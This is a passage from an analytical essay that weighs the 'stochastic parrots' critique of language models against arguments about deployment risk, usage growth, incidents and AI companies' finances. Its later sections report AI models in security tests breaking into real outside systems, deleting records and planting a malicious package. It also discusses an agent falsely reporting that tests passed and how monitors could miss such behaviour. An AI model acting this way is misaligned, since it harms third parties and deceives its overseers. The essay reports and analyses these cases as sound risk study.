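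Kagan-Kans also sees a contradiction in what the critics say about jobs. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow calls the models "spicy autocomplete" but also warns that bosses are firing productive workers and replacing them with "janky AI". Kagan-Kans finds this picture "practically Cubist", because in it managers fill jobs with something that cannot do them. But managers can make that mistake, or can decide that worse work is acceptable if it is cheap enough. The harm then comes from the decision to deploy the system, so Doctorow is also making a deployment argument, about a system he thinks works badly.

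Kagan-Kans's main fear is political. People who think AI is fake have no reason to regulate it or prepare for it, because they expect the bubble to burst by itself. Kempt and Lavie also worry that members of the public who know models only as parrots may underestimate them, become more vulnerable to the risks of using them and feel less need for regulation. Kempt and Lavie think this error comes from confusing kind with quality, since a model's speech can be fundamentally different from a person's without being worse.

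This is a reasonable conjecture, but Kempt and Lavie offer no survey or experiment that measures the metaphor's effect on readers. Kagan-Kans's essay contains some evidence against it. Alex Bores, a New York legislator whose campaign for Congress emphasized AI regulation, told him that constituents worried about what AI can do and did not dismiss it. Bender and colleagues, who coined the metaphor, also asked in 2021 whether policy could regulate how people use large models and whether developers could watermark generated text so that others could detect it. Someone who accepts the whole critique can therefore want strict regulation without fearing a very capable system.

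### What the critics say about use and money

Defenders of the deployment argument are mostly wrong when they accuse "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" of ignoring how companies use language models and who pays for them. On the first page, Bender and colleagues describe institutions as "seemingly competing to produce ever larger LMs" (language models). They cite a finding that the computation used to train the largest systems grew 300,000-fold in six years. They also write that newer models differ from older ones in the size of their training data and in the "spheres of influence they can possibly affect", and that growth in both creates new kinds of risk. That is close to the first premise of the deployment argument.

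The paper itself lists Gyges's example, services that write term papers automatically, among the ways people might misuse fluent text. Bender and colleagues also discuss models hidden inside larger systems. When a company uses one to classify people's texts, its biases can affect decisions without the user or the person concerned seeing a generated sentence. They recommend "pre-mortems", in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes, partly because the field measured average performance and showed off its best examples but rarely examined the worst case. They also call for special care with any system that imitates people, because they expect such imitation to cause "extreme harms".

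Bender and colleagues consider who bears the costs of large models and which researchers the expense shuts out, but they say little about what drives institutions to compete. They address their advice mainly to researchers, who can follow it and still work for a company that has to please its investors.

Bender says that people who look for political economy in the phrase "stochastic parrot" are making a category error, because the phrase describes a kind of program and can't also explain who funds it, who profits and who has power over whom. Her answer is fair, and the critics do discuss these subjects elsewhere. In her encyclopedia article, Bender writes that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, which John McCarthy and his colleagues used in a 1950s grant proposal to tie together unrelated projects and appeal to a funder. Military and intelligence agencies paid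 for much of the early research, and governments cut their support after critical reports in 1966 in the United States and 1973 in Britain. She also writes about companies that exploit the workers who prepare training data.

In her October 2024 interview, published by Bender and colleagues, she describes a US Department of Homeland Security presentation on its AI work. The department wanted to protect intellectual property, by which it meant the companies' trained models and not the work of the people whose text the companies had collected. The sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* with Bender, calls AI "a cudgel against the working class" in an interview with Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*. Gebru recently discussed the power of technology billionaires as well as the models on Duran's podcast, and according to Duran she thinks the industry's data centres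 are not really necessary.

Bender's reply also counts against people who use her phrase to dismiss warnings. If it is a category error to expect a description of a program to explain an industry, it is also a mistake to expect that description to show how much harm the industry can do. Someone who hears that an agent has access to a hospital's records and answers that it is "only a stochastic parrot" is using the phrase for a purpose that Bender says it was never meant to serve.

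### Critics who accept that the systems work

Some critics accept that the models have improved but think this changes little. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (2026) agrees that agents handle complex tasks better than earlier systems and can rewrite code until it works. He calls a group of interacting agents a "stochastic flock" because each one is still a parrot. He worries about what happens when people use the flock's output, and coins "slopware" for programs that people generate faster than anyone can review. One of his examples is a household budget calculator that works for the single man who requested it but leads to overdraft fees for a single mother because of a number fixed in the code. In another, a small town generates a program to schedule rubbish collection and finds that the program has been sending residents' requests to a spreadsheet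 that it deletes every night.

Both programs seem to work at first, so a better demonstration would not reveal the problem. Salvaggio argues that errors in such systems build up unnoticed until one harms somebody, such as a retiree who wrongly loses benefits. He adds that the agents' code is harder to trace or audit than a single chatbot answer. This is also an argument about deployment, and it gives a reason for caution.

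In a later post on his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio writes that expert critiques of language models never depended on the models being useless. He blames the confusion partly on "lazy critique" from people who expect users to realise one day that the models do nothing for them. He sees no point in telling someone who has a real use for Claude Code that it doesn't work, if that person would listen to an argument about hidden labour or energy use. He had stopped using the parrot metaphor for agents after noticing that many people stop listening when they hear it. Bender thinks the hostility to the phrase is related to misogyny, and Salvaggio agrees. But she was unhappy with his essay, which opens with the sentence "AI technology is advancing". She asked which systems he meant, how he measured the advance and what he thought the models could do that she and her co-authors denied.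 He answered that they generate text, code and images that sometimes give people what they want.

Salvaggio is right about many of the critiques. A data centre uses the same electricity whether or not the answers are good, and workers who label violent images suffer in either case. But usefulness still matters to the overall judgement, because Bender and colleagues asked researchers to consider whether the benefits of larger models outweigh the risks, and they counted wasted research effort among the drawbacks. If the models have since proved hard theorems, the benefits are larger than a reader of the 2021 paper would have guessed and less of the effort was wasted, though the other drawbacks remain.

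Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, reject both the critics who use the parrot to dismiss the models and those who soften their critique as the models improve. They care about "what kind of working is happening and at whose cost". They want to keep the metaphor but use it more precisely, to specify what people give up when they hand over thinking to a program that matches statistical patterns. They are especially concerned about mental and care work that women have usually done.

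The student who hands in a generated essay illustrates the critics' point. The essay may deserve a good mark, but the student has had no practice in reading, arguing or revising. That loss is real, but it does not depend on how a language model works. A student who paid a friend to write the essay would lose the same practice, even though the friend understood what they wrote.

### Where the mechanism matters

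Gyges calls the claim that models are stochastic parrots "either irrelevant or completely wrong". A fact about how a model works is irrelevant to risk only if learning it should not change anyone's estimate of the harm. If it should change the estimate without settling it, the fact is relevant but not decisive. The formula for expected harm has no term for mechanism, but nobody knows in advance what share of uses will go wrong, and facts about the mechanism can help people estimate that share.

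Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent will fail badly in a hospital where nobody has tried it. She then learns that it passed its tests by relying on accidental cues, and that such reliance is four times as common among agents that go on to fail as among those that don't. Her estimate of the odds of failure rises from 1:4 to 4:4, or a probability of 50%. Learning that the agent is more like a parrot than she had thought makes her more worried because her main concern is accidents, though it might reasonably relieve an engineer worried about terrorists.

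#### Predicting failure in new conditions

A record of safe use is weak evidence about how a system will behave under different conditions. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is probably below about 3 in 10,000, since at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no failures. This estimate holds only if future tasks resemble past ones. A record of ordinary journeys would not have revealed how badly one of the New York taxi models handled detours, but someone who had reconstructed its map of the city could have predicted it.

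In a footnote to her encyclopedia article, Bender argues that claims about what a model can do extrapolate from a finite set of test questions and are unsupported without a theory of how the system produces good answers. This demand is reasonable for claims about new conditions but too strict for a single result, because we can observe that a model passed a test without knowing how it did so. Claims that a model will fail in new conditions also need a theory, and "it recombines text" is too vague to predict which tasks the model will fail.

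Kempt and Lavie propose, more specifically, that a model can fail to distinguish two problems with a similar structure even when one difference in the facts should change the answer. The arithmetic problem about the small kiwis fits this description. Testers can therefore look for failures in cases that closely resemble familiar ones but differ in a detail that matters.

Mechanism also matters when agents check each other's work, as they do in Salvaggio's flocks. If two reviewers each miss 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spots, the second may miss the same 10% as the first and so add nothing. A company might learn which case applies from what its reviewers were trained on and how they work, but not from how many it uses.

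#### Judging whether a system has goals or can deceive

Suppose an agent reports that it ran the tests and they all passed, but it never ran them. It may have produced the sentence because reports of programming work usually end that way. Or its internal state may represent that it skipped the tests, and training may have taught it to hide such facts because people gave high scores to reports of success. The same sentence carries a different risk in each case. In the first, the agent will probably make the same mistake about as often under observation as in ordinary use. In the second, it may report honestly whenever there are signs that someone will check.

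The recombination claim can't rule out strategic lies, because human writing is full of people who lie to get what they want, and a system that recombined it well could produce such lies too. Researchers can instead use the methods that worked on the Othello model to look for an internal representation of whether the tests ran, alter it and see whether the system's report changes. This experiment could show whether better instructions would fix the problem or whether developers need to change what they reward, though it would not show whether the system "really" intends to deceive.

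The same applies to monitoring. Kempt and Lavie note that how reasoning models work greatly affects how people can monitor and control them. If the steps an agent writes determine what it does next, a monitor can read them and stop the agent before it acts. But a monitor that relied on explanations like Claude's account of its own addition would be reading a plausible description of a process the model didn't use.

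#### Forecasting how far progress will go

Beliefs about how models work matter most for forecasts, because nobody can observe a system that does not exist yet. If models can only rearrange what people have written, their progress should slow as developers run out of new text. If reinforcement learning can teach them methods that no one wrote down, progress will depend more on computing power and on how many tasks a program can check. In autumn 2025, n+1 predicted that improvement, "already slowing", would stall. Transformer's essay points out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released three much more capable models within weeks.

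One failed forecast doesn't show that there is no limit to what these systems can do. Kempt and Lavie discuss a mathematical argument by van Rooij and colleagues (2024) that recreating human-level thinking by computation would take impossible amounts of resources. Kempt and Lavie reply that reasoning models can already correct their own mistakes, so the approach deserves to be taken seriously, and that merely pointing out how machines differ from people leads us to underestimate machines. Even if the mathematical argument is sound, it applies only to recreating human thinking as a whole, and a system could become very good at breaking into computer networks while remaining far from that.

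Some limits that follow from a model's design stop applying when developers use the model differently. A Transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, which restricts the problems it can solve in a single step. Kempt and Lavie cite a 2024 result by Merrill and Sabharwal that a Transformer which first writes out intermediate steps can solve every problem that a single-step one can, as well as some that it can't. A forecaster who relied on a correct proof of what a model could not do in a single step would therefore have underestimated what the same model could do by writing out intermediate steps.

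## Records of systems in use and of incidents

According to the deployment argument, risk depends partly on how many people use a system and what it can reach. The companies that sell the systems hold most records of their use. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 800 million by that October and more than 900 million in February 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI told reporters in early December 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users.

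These totals probably count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* refers to a study in which OpenAI acknowledges that one person with several accounts or devices can appear as several users. Even if a quarter of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 900 million people would remain.

People also seem to use ChatGPT more as they get used to it. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), a post on OpenAI's website, reports that people on individual plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. They had also tried about twice as many distinct tasks. Friar does not say whether the average includes people who had stopped using ChatGPT by then. If it excludes them, part of the increase is only because keen users are more likely to stay.

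Figures for companies are much lower. Basu (2026) reports in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* that 23.1% of firms in the United States pay for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 3.5% in India. These percentages leave out employees who use free accounts at work and include firms that hardly use the subscriptions they bought.

### What agents can reach

OpenAI's Dots are personal agents inside ChatGPT that keep working after the user closes the app. A Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 for individual subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December opened them to those paying $20. It could afford the wider release because its newer models need less computing power. OpenAI says one of them, GPT-6.2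 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks.

In one example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Companies on the Enterprise plan get Dots unless they opt out.

Users in the United States approve a Dot's purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, and OpenAI plans to give Dots their own email addresses (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). Dots can also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). Requiring approval for purchases is a useful check, but it doesn't prevent an agent from emailing the wrong attachment or making a mistaken change to an account it has already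 signed in to.

Agents also write and run code, most intensively at the companies that make them. Friar reports that OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. She adds that people still set the priorities and judge the results. But a researcher with an average share of that work has almost 25 hours of agent activity to judge in an eight-hour day, too much to follow step by step.

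### How small failure rates add up

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose one in ten of ChatGPT's paying users gives an agent one task a day, for a total of about 10 million tasks. Suppose also that one task in 10,000 goes wrong in a way that would harm somebody, and that people or software catch 95% of those failures in time. The agents would then cause 50 harms a day. If the developer halved the failure rate while use grew fivefold, the number would rise to 125.

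| Hypothetical case | Tasks a day | Harmful failures | Share uncaught | Harms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Safer agents, more use | 50 million | 1 in 20,000 | 5% | 125 |
| The same, with better checks | 50 million | 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 50 |
| The same, with laxer checks | 50 million | 1 in 20,000 | 10% | 250 |

The checks would have to miss only 2% of failures to bring harms back to 50 a day. They could easily get worse instead, because someone who has approved 200 correct purchases may not look closely at the next one. The same effect may explain Bender's suggestion that a search tool can be more dangerous when it is right more often.

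In the table, every harm counts equally and every failure is independent. But most of the 50 might be wrong grocery orders, and one might empty a bank account. Millions of agents also run on the same few models, so a faulty update could cause years' worth of failures in an afternoon. Nobody outside the companies has the data to replace these invented rates with real ones.

### A wrong translation

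The software's only part in the incident from the 2021 paper was to mistranslate a Facebook post, turning "good morning" into "attack them". A Palestinian man had posted the greeting with a picture of himself leaning against a bulldozer at the Israeli settlement where he worked. Israeli police arrested him in October 2017 on suspicion of incitement, then released him. According to Inquirer Technology's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017), police confirmed only that they had arrested someone by mistake. The other details come from the newspaper Haaretz, whose report the police would neither confirm nor deny.

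Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous* also quotes Haaretz's report that no Arabic-speaking officer read the post before the arrest. An officer who knew Arabic could have stopped the arrest by reading two words. The harm required a wrong phrase and readers who trusted it and had the power to arrest people. It could happen without the software understanding anything, and software that understood the greeting would have prevented it.

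### The lawsuits against Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company in federal court in Florida over her 14-year-old son's death by suicide that February. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character (Newswav, *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot*). Other families brought similar cases in Colorado, New York and Texas.

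In January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was "in principle" (Nolan, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, 2026), and the parties did not disclose its terms. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October, citing its legal troubles as one of the reasons (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

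The settlement contains no finding that the chatbot contributed to her son's death, so Garcia's claim remains an allegation. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. JURIST notes that the boy had been struggling with his mental health, which makes it harder to tell whether the chatbot contributed.

Counting deaths among users would not show whether a chatbot contributes to suicide either. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 people of a certain age die by suicide each year, and that 2 million people of that age use a chatbot that has no effect on their suicide risk. About 200 of those users would still die by suicide that year. To show that a chatbot adds to the number, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who don't use it, or closely examine the conversations in individual cases.

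If the allegations are true, they are an example of the danger that Bender and colleagues saw in fluent text with nobody answerable for it. The harm would have required replies good enough for a lonely teenager to become attached to their apparent author. That attachment would not depend on whether the model understood him, but understanding might have changed what the model wrote when he was in distress, so the lack of it could be part of the danger.

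### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

The most serious incidents of 2026 required capable systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic then searched its own test records and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of outside organisations. It later found a fourth.

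*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes all four incidents, which happened in seven test runs. In each run, the model had to complete a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard security test that involves retrieving hidden information from a target machine. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in bounds. As is normal in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic adds to its released products.

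During an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It acknowledged in its written reasoning that the company was real, but assumed the exercise covered the attack. An internal research model broke into outside accounts after concluding that it was working in a replica of the entire internet. It stopped when it recognised its mistake, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the episode. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

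In July, Anthropic called these incidents closer to operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In its later assessment, the company says it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on Claude's own statements. It now judges the behaviour misaligned, meaning that the models acted against their developer's intentions. It identifies "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence to justify continuing, and "recklessness", in which it pursues a task even when doing so could cause harm. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned exercise.

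Some of the evidence for this judgement comes from experiments on the Mythos 5 record. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model partway through the record and edited what it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the preceding text, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.

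A defender of the parrot metaphor could explain that contrast without mentioning bias. By then the text contained many statements that the environment was simulated, and a program that continues text would tend to add another. Anthropic has weak evidence from the model's internal activity that some of these statements were more confident than its internal state, or inconsistent with it, which suggests this explanation is incomplete. The package reached 15 systems whichever explanation is right, but the answer matters to anyone trying to fix the behaviour.

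The incidents count against the view that such a system gets things right only by chance. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work, and each attack needed many successful steps. A system that strung words together at random would not have got into a security company's database. Because the models could carry out these attacks, their errors about what was real or permitted were dangerous.

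### How much human error explains

Anthropic believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. TechSpot reports that a misunderstanding caused the misconfiguration and quotes the company's description of a "failure of operational security". Ross McKerchar, who writes for the security firm Sophos, had earlier described OpenAI's case as more about containment than about an attacker. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's case. He thinks that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome. Analysts quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* say that neither company's models would have hacked anyone without prompting.

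In *Things I Read About AI in 2026*, Salvaggio (2026) calls 2026 "the year of rogue AI that wasn't". He is suspicious of any account that makes software the main character. His most serious example is an American strike on a school in Iran that killed more than 120 children, after which much of the coverage was about whether Claude was to blame. He quotes Kevin T. Baker, who wrote about the military's targeting software and objected that the phrase "AI error" presented a killing by American forces as something that better guardrails could have prevented. The same caution applies to the cybersecurity tests, in which people told the models to attack, left out the limits of the exercise, removed the safeguards and failed to close the connection.

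Misconfiguration can't explain all of these incidents. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was meant to be isolated.

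Each of the four incidents required both human error and the model's behaviour, so the two aren't competing explanations. In Anthropic's simulated reconstruction of such a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. At those rates, if testers made ten such mistakes in a year, Mythos 5 would do serious harm in about eight cases and the newer models in about three. Testers who made no mistakes would prevent all of these cases. The real rates may be lower, because the only solution to the reconstructed exercise lay outside the permitted systems. The newer models also acted only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

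People who install agents in hospitals and offices will make configuration mistakes too. A system that is safe only when everyone configures it correctly is not very safe, even if every incident is attributed to human error. Monitoring software can make up for some of these mistakes. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, reliably catch this behaviour. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Agents and their monitors can fail together, so the share of failures that go uncaught, 5% in the hypothetical, may change as agents take on longer tasks.

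### From single cases to rates

TechSpot reports that Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, or about one in 23,500. The review included every run in which Anthropic thought the model could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did, so this is not the rate at which Claude misbehaves when it can. In the reconstruction, where every run offered the opportunity, the rate for one model was 80%. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent will harm somebody in ordinary office work, where nobody has told it to attack anything.

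Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from its tests and training. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own records, though a Claude model may share the blind spots of the models it reviews. The original search, which also relied on an AI agent, had missed a whole set of transcripts. Anthropic found the fourth incident only while collecting records for METR, an independent evaluator it had asked to investigate.

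Published records leave out some harms and much uneventful use. A company that never searches its records has no incidents to disclose, so the companies with the most known incidents may be the most careful or the most open. A family whose child was harmed may never learn what a chatbot wrote. Journalists are also more likely to cover one break-in than ten million uneventful refund requests. A tally of published cases therefore can't show whether agents are becoming safer, even if it rises every year. Anthropic wrote that its first three cases "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison" and that it had to be cautious about drawing conclusions.

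These cases do not establish a risk of catastrophe either. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned exercise, and in some of them the model tried to stop. Anyone who argues that such incidents point to a disaster people could not contain must show that future systems would have wider access and persist against determined resistance, and that defenders would fail to respond. The incidents support parts of that argument, since Mythos 5 persisted despite considerable contrary evidence. They also show a weakness in the usual reassurance, because Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

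### Is adoption slow enough to leave time to adapt?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to have large effects on the economy and society. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) separates the invention of new methods from the development of products and from their adoption. In an example from Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new work, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the technology has spread only once many law firms use the tool. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in research need not cause sudden economic or social change.

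In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic measures. They recommend that governments focus on reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. They think drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

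Consumers have taken up chatbots quickly. ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook needed eight and a half (The News in Data, *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*). Growth has slowed, however. Weekly users doubled in the eight months to October 2025, then rose by half over the next fourteen months. Opening an app once a week is also a much smaller change than reorganising a hospital around it. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) describes people taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

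The figures for firms fit the slow view better. If fewer than a quarter of American firms pay for AI, most of the economy has hardly begun the reorganisation that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to take decades. Their forecast about the economy held up reasonably well in 2026, although one year is limited evidence for a forecast that spans decades.

The conclusion that people have time to adapt doesn't hold for every kind of harm. The harm Garcia alleged required a teenager with access to an app, and no company had to change how it worked. The cybersecurity incidents happened during tests, in Narayanan and Kapoor's invention stage, before adoption could matter. Adoption can also be quick once people have the product. Dots went from a $100 plan to a $20 one in about two months, and tens of millions of subscribers who had signed up for a chatbot could then switch on an agent.

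In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" some break with the past occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He also acknowledges that the change has come first to software engineering and AI research. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays is consistent with that observation, though it measures how much work agents do, not how much faster the research goes. Slow adoption may give a law firm years to decide what an agent should be allowed to access, but the AI companies running the tests in which the models broke out have had much less time.

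## Financial records and the pressure to build and release

AI companies decide for themselves how long to test a model, and they do so while owing a great deal of money for computers. Many people who worry about how the systems are used believe that companies need revenue from the computing capacity they buy, that they get it through wider use and agents with more access, and that each release by a rival then gives them a reason to finish testing sooner. The financial figures for late 2026 support the early steps of this account much better than the last one.

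### Capacity that has to earn its keep

Four large technology companies raised their planned capital expenditure (capex) during 2026, according to figures collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Capex is spending on long-lived things such as buildings and equipment.

| Company | Planned 2026 capex, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
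| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter alone, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the total for the year could reach $828 billion, including up to $88 billion from SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's AI company xAI. Some of that total is for warehouses and rockets. All five companies except Microsoft had negative free cash flow in the third quarter, meaning that they spent more on capital investment than their operations brought in.

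Companies can cancel next year's plans more easily than signed contracts. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* that Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started, some of which run for 30 years. The companies count their commitments differently, and the total includes items such as Amazon's content deals, so it is only a rough guide to what they owe for AI.

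A hypothetical case shows how such costs affect a release date. A company borrows $10 billion at 6% a year to buy chips that will last five years. The chips lose $2 billion in value each year and the interest adds $600 million, so owning them costs $50 million a week before electricity. If a new model would bring in an extra $20 million a week, delaying its release for eight more weeks of testing would cost $160 million in lost revenue. The chips can run the older model in the meantime, so the cost of a delay depends on how much more customers would pay for the new one. That cost rises sharply if customers are about to leave for a competitor.

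OpenAI is under the most obvious strain. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, spending about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, puts the operating loss at $13.5 billion. Adjusted figures usually leave out some costs, which may explain the difference.

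*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months before and about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Annualised revenue extends a short period's revenue to a full year, so a single month at $4.2 billion is enough to give $50 billion. OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year, 80% more than it forecast in January, and another $40 billion next year, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). It had also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and by 6 November it had raised only about $11 billion. Even so, a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it has $130 billion on its balance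 sheet, which would last almost three years at the 2026 rate if it were all cash.

Anthropic has more revenue, about $17 billion in the third quarter by Huxiu's account, and its investors expect much more. On 19 November it sold 980 million shares at $83 each in the largest initial public offering on record (ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)), raising $81.3 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). At the end of the first day the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors later valued it at ten times revenue, Anthropic would need $175 billion a year, more than two and a half times its current revenue, just to hold that closing share price. Anthropic is therefore under pressure to grow too, even though its sales are already booming.

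### Selling more, and selling access

The 100 million people who pay for ChatGPT would bring in $24 billion a year if each paid $20 a month, which is less than half of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Advertising adds about $3 billion. The rest of its revenue, and any growth, depend heavily on selling more to businesses and persuading subscribers to pay for more expensive plans. Forlini quotes OpenAI as saying its annualised revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter.

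Agents appeal to AI companies because customers will pay more for finished work than for conversation, and an agent with access to someone's email, calendar and bank card can finish more of it. The companies then spend the revenue on more capacity, a cycle Todd (2026) calls a flywheel in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He estimates that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in the part of 2026 he covers.

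It is less certain that the need for revenue explains any particular decision to widen access. OpenAI opened Dots to its $20 plan after two months of flat revenue, which is consistent with a need for sales, but the lower running costs of its newer models could also explain the timing.

The launch of GPT-6.2 on 17 November suggests that developers spend less on a model after a poor release. Theo Browne, a well-known developer with early access, sent OpenAI a long letter of complaint while testing the model and later published it as "Why I hate GPT-6.2 Astra". OpenAI released the model anyway, and Sam Altman admitted that day that much still had to be done to make it easier to work with. According to Huxiu, GPT-6.2's share of spending by developers was 5.9%, against 23.9% for GPT-6 over the same period after its release. Google released Neon in late November, and Amazon released Ergo a few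 days later.

These complaints were about usefulness, so they are no evidence that OpenAI hurried its safety tests. But they do show that customers quickly punish a flaw they can see. In the first month, hardly any customers will notice a flaw that matters once in 10,000 tasks, so a company has much less commercial reason to delay a release over it.

### Why two cautious companies might both cut corners

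*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 report by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how far rivalry could push developers to neglect safety even when they know that haste is dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Team i has a capability xᵢ, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest xᵢ − sᵢ finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability sᵢ and otherwise causes a disaster.

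A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team's payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

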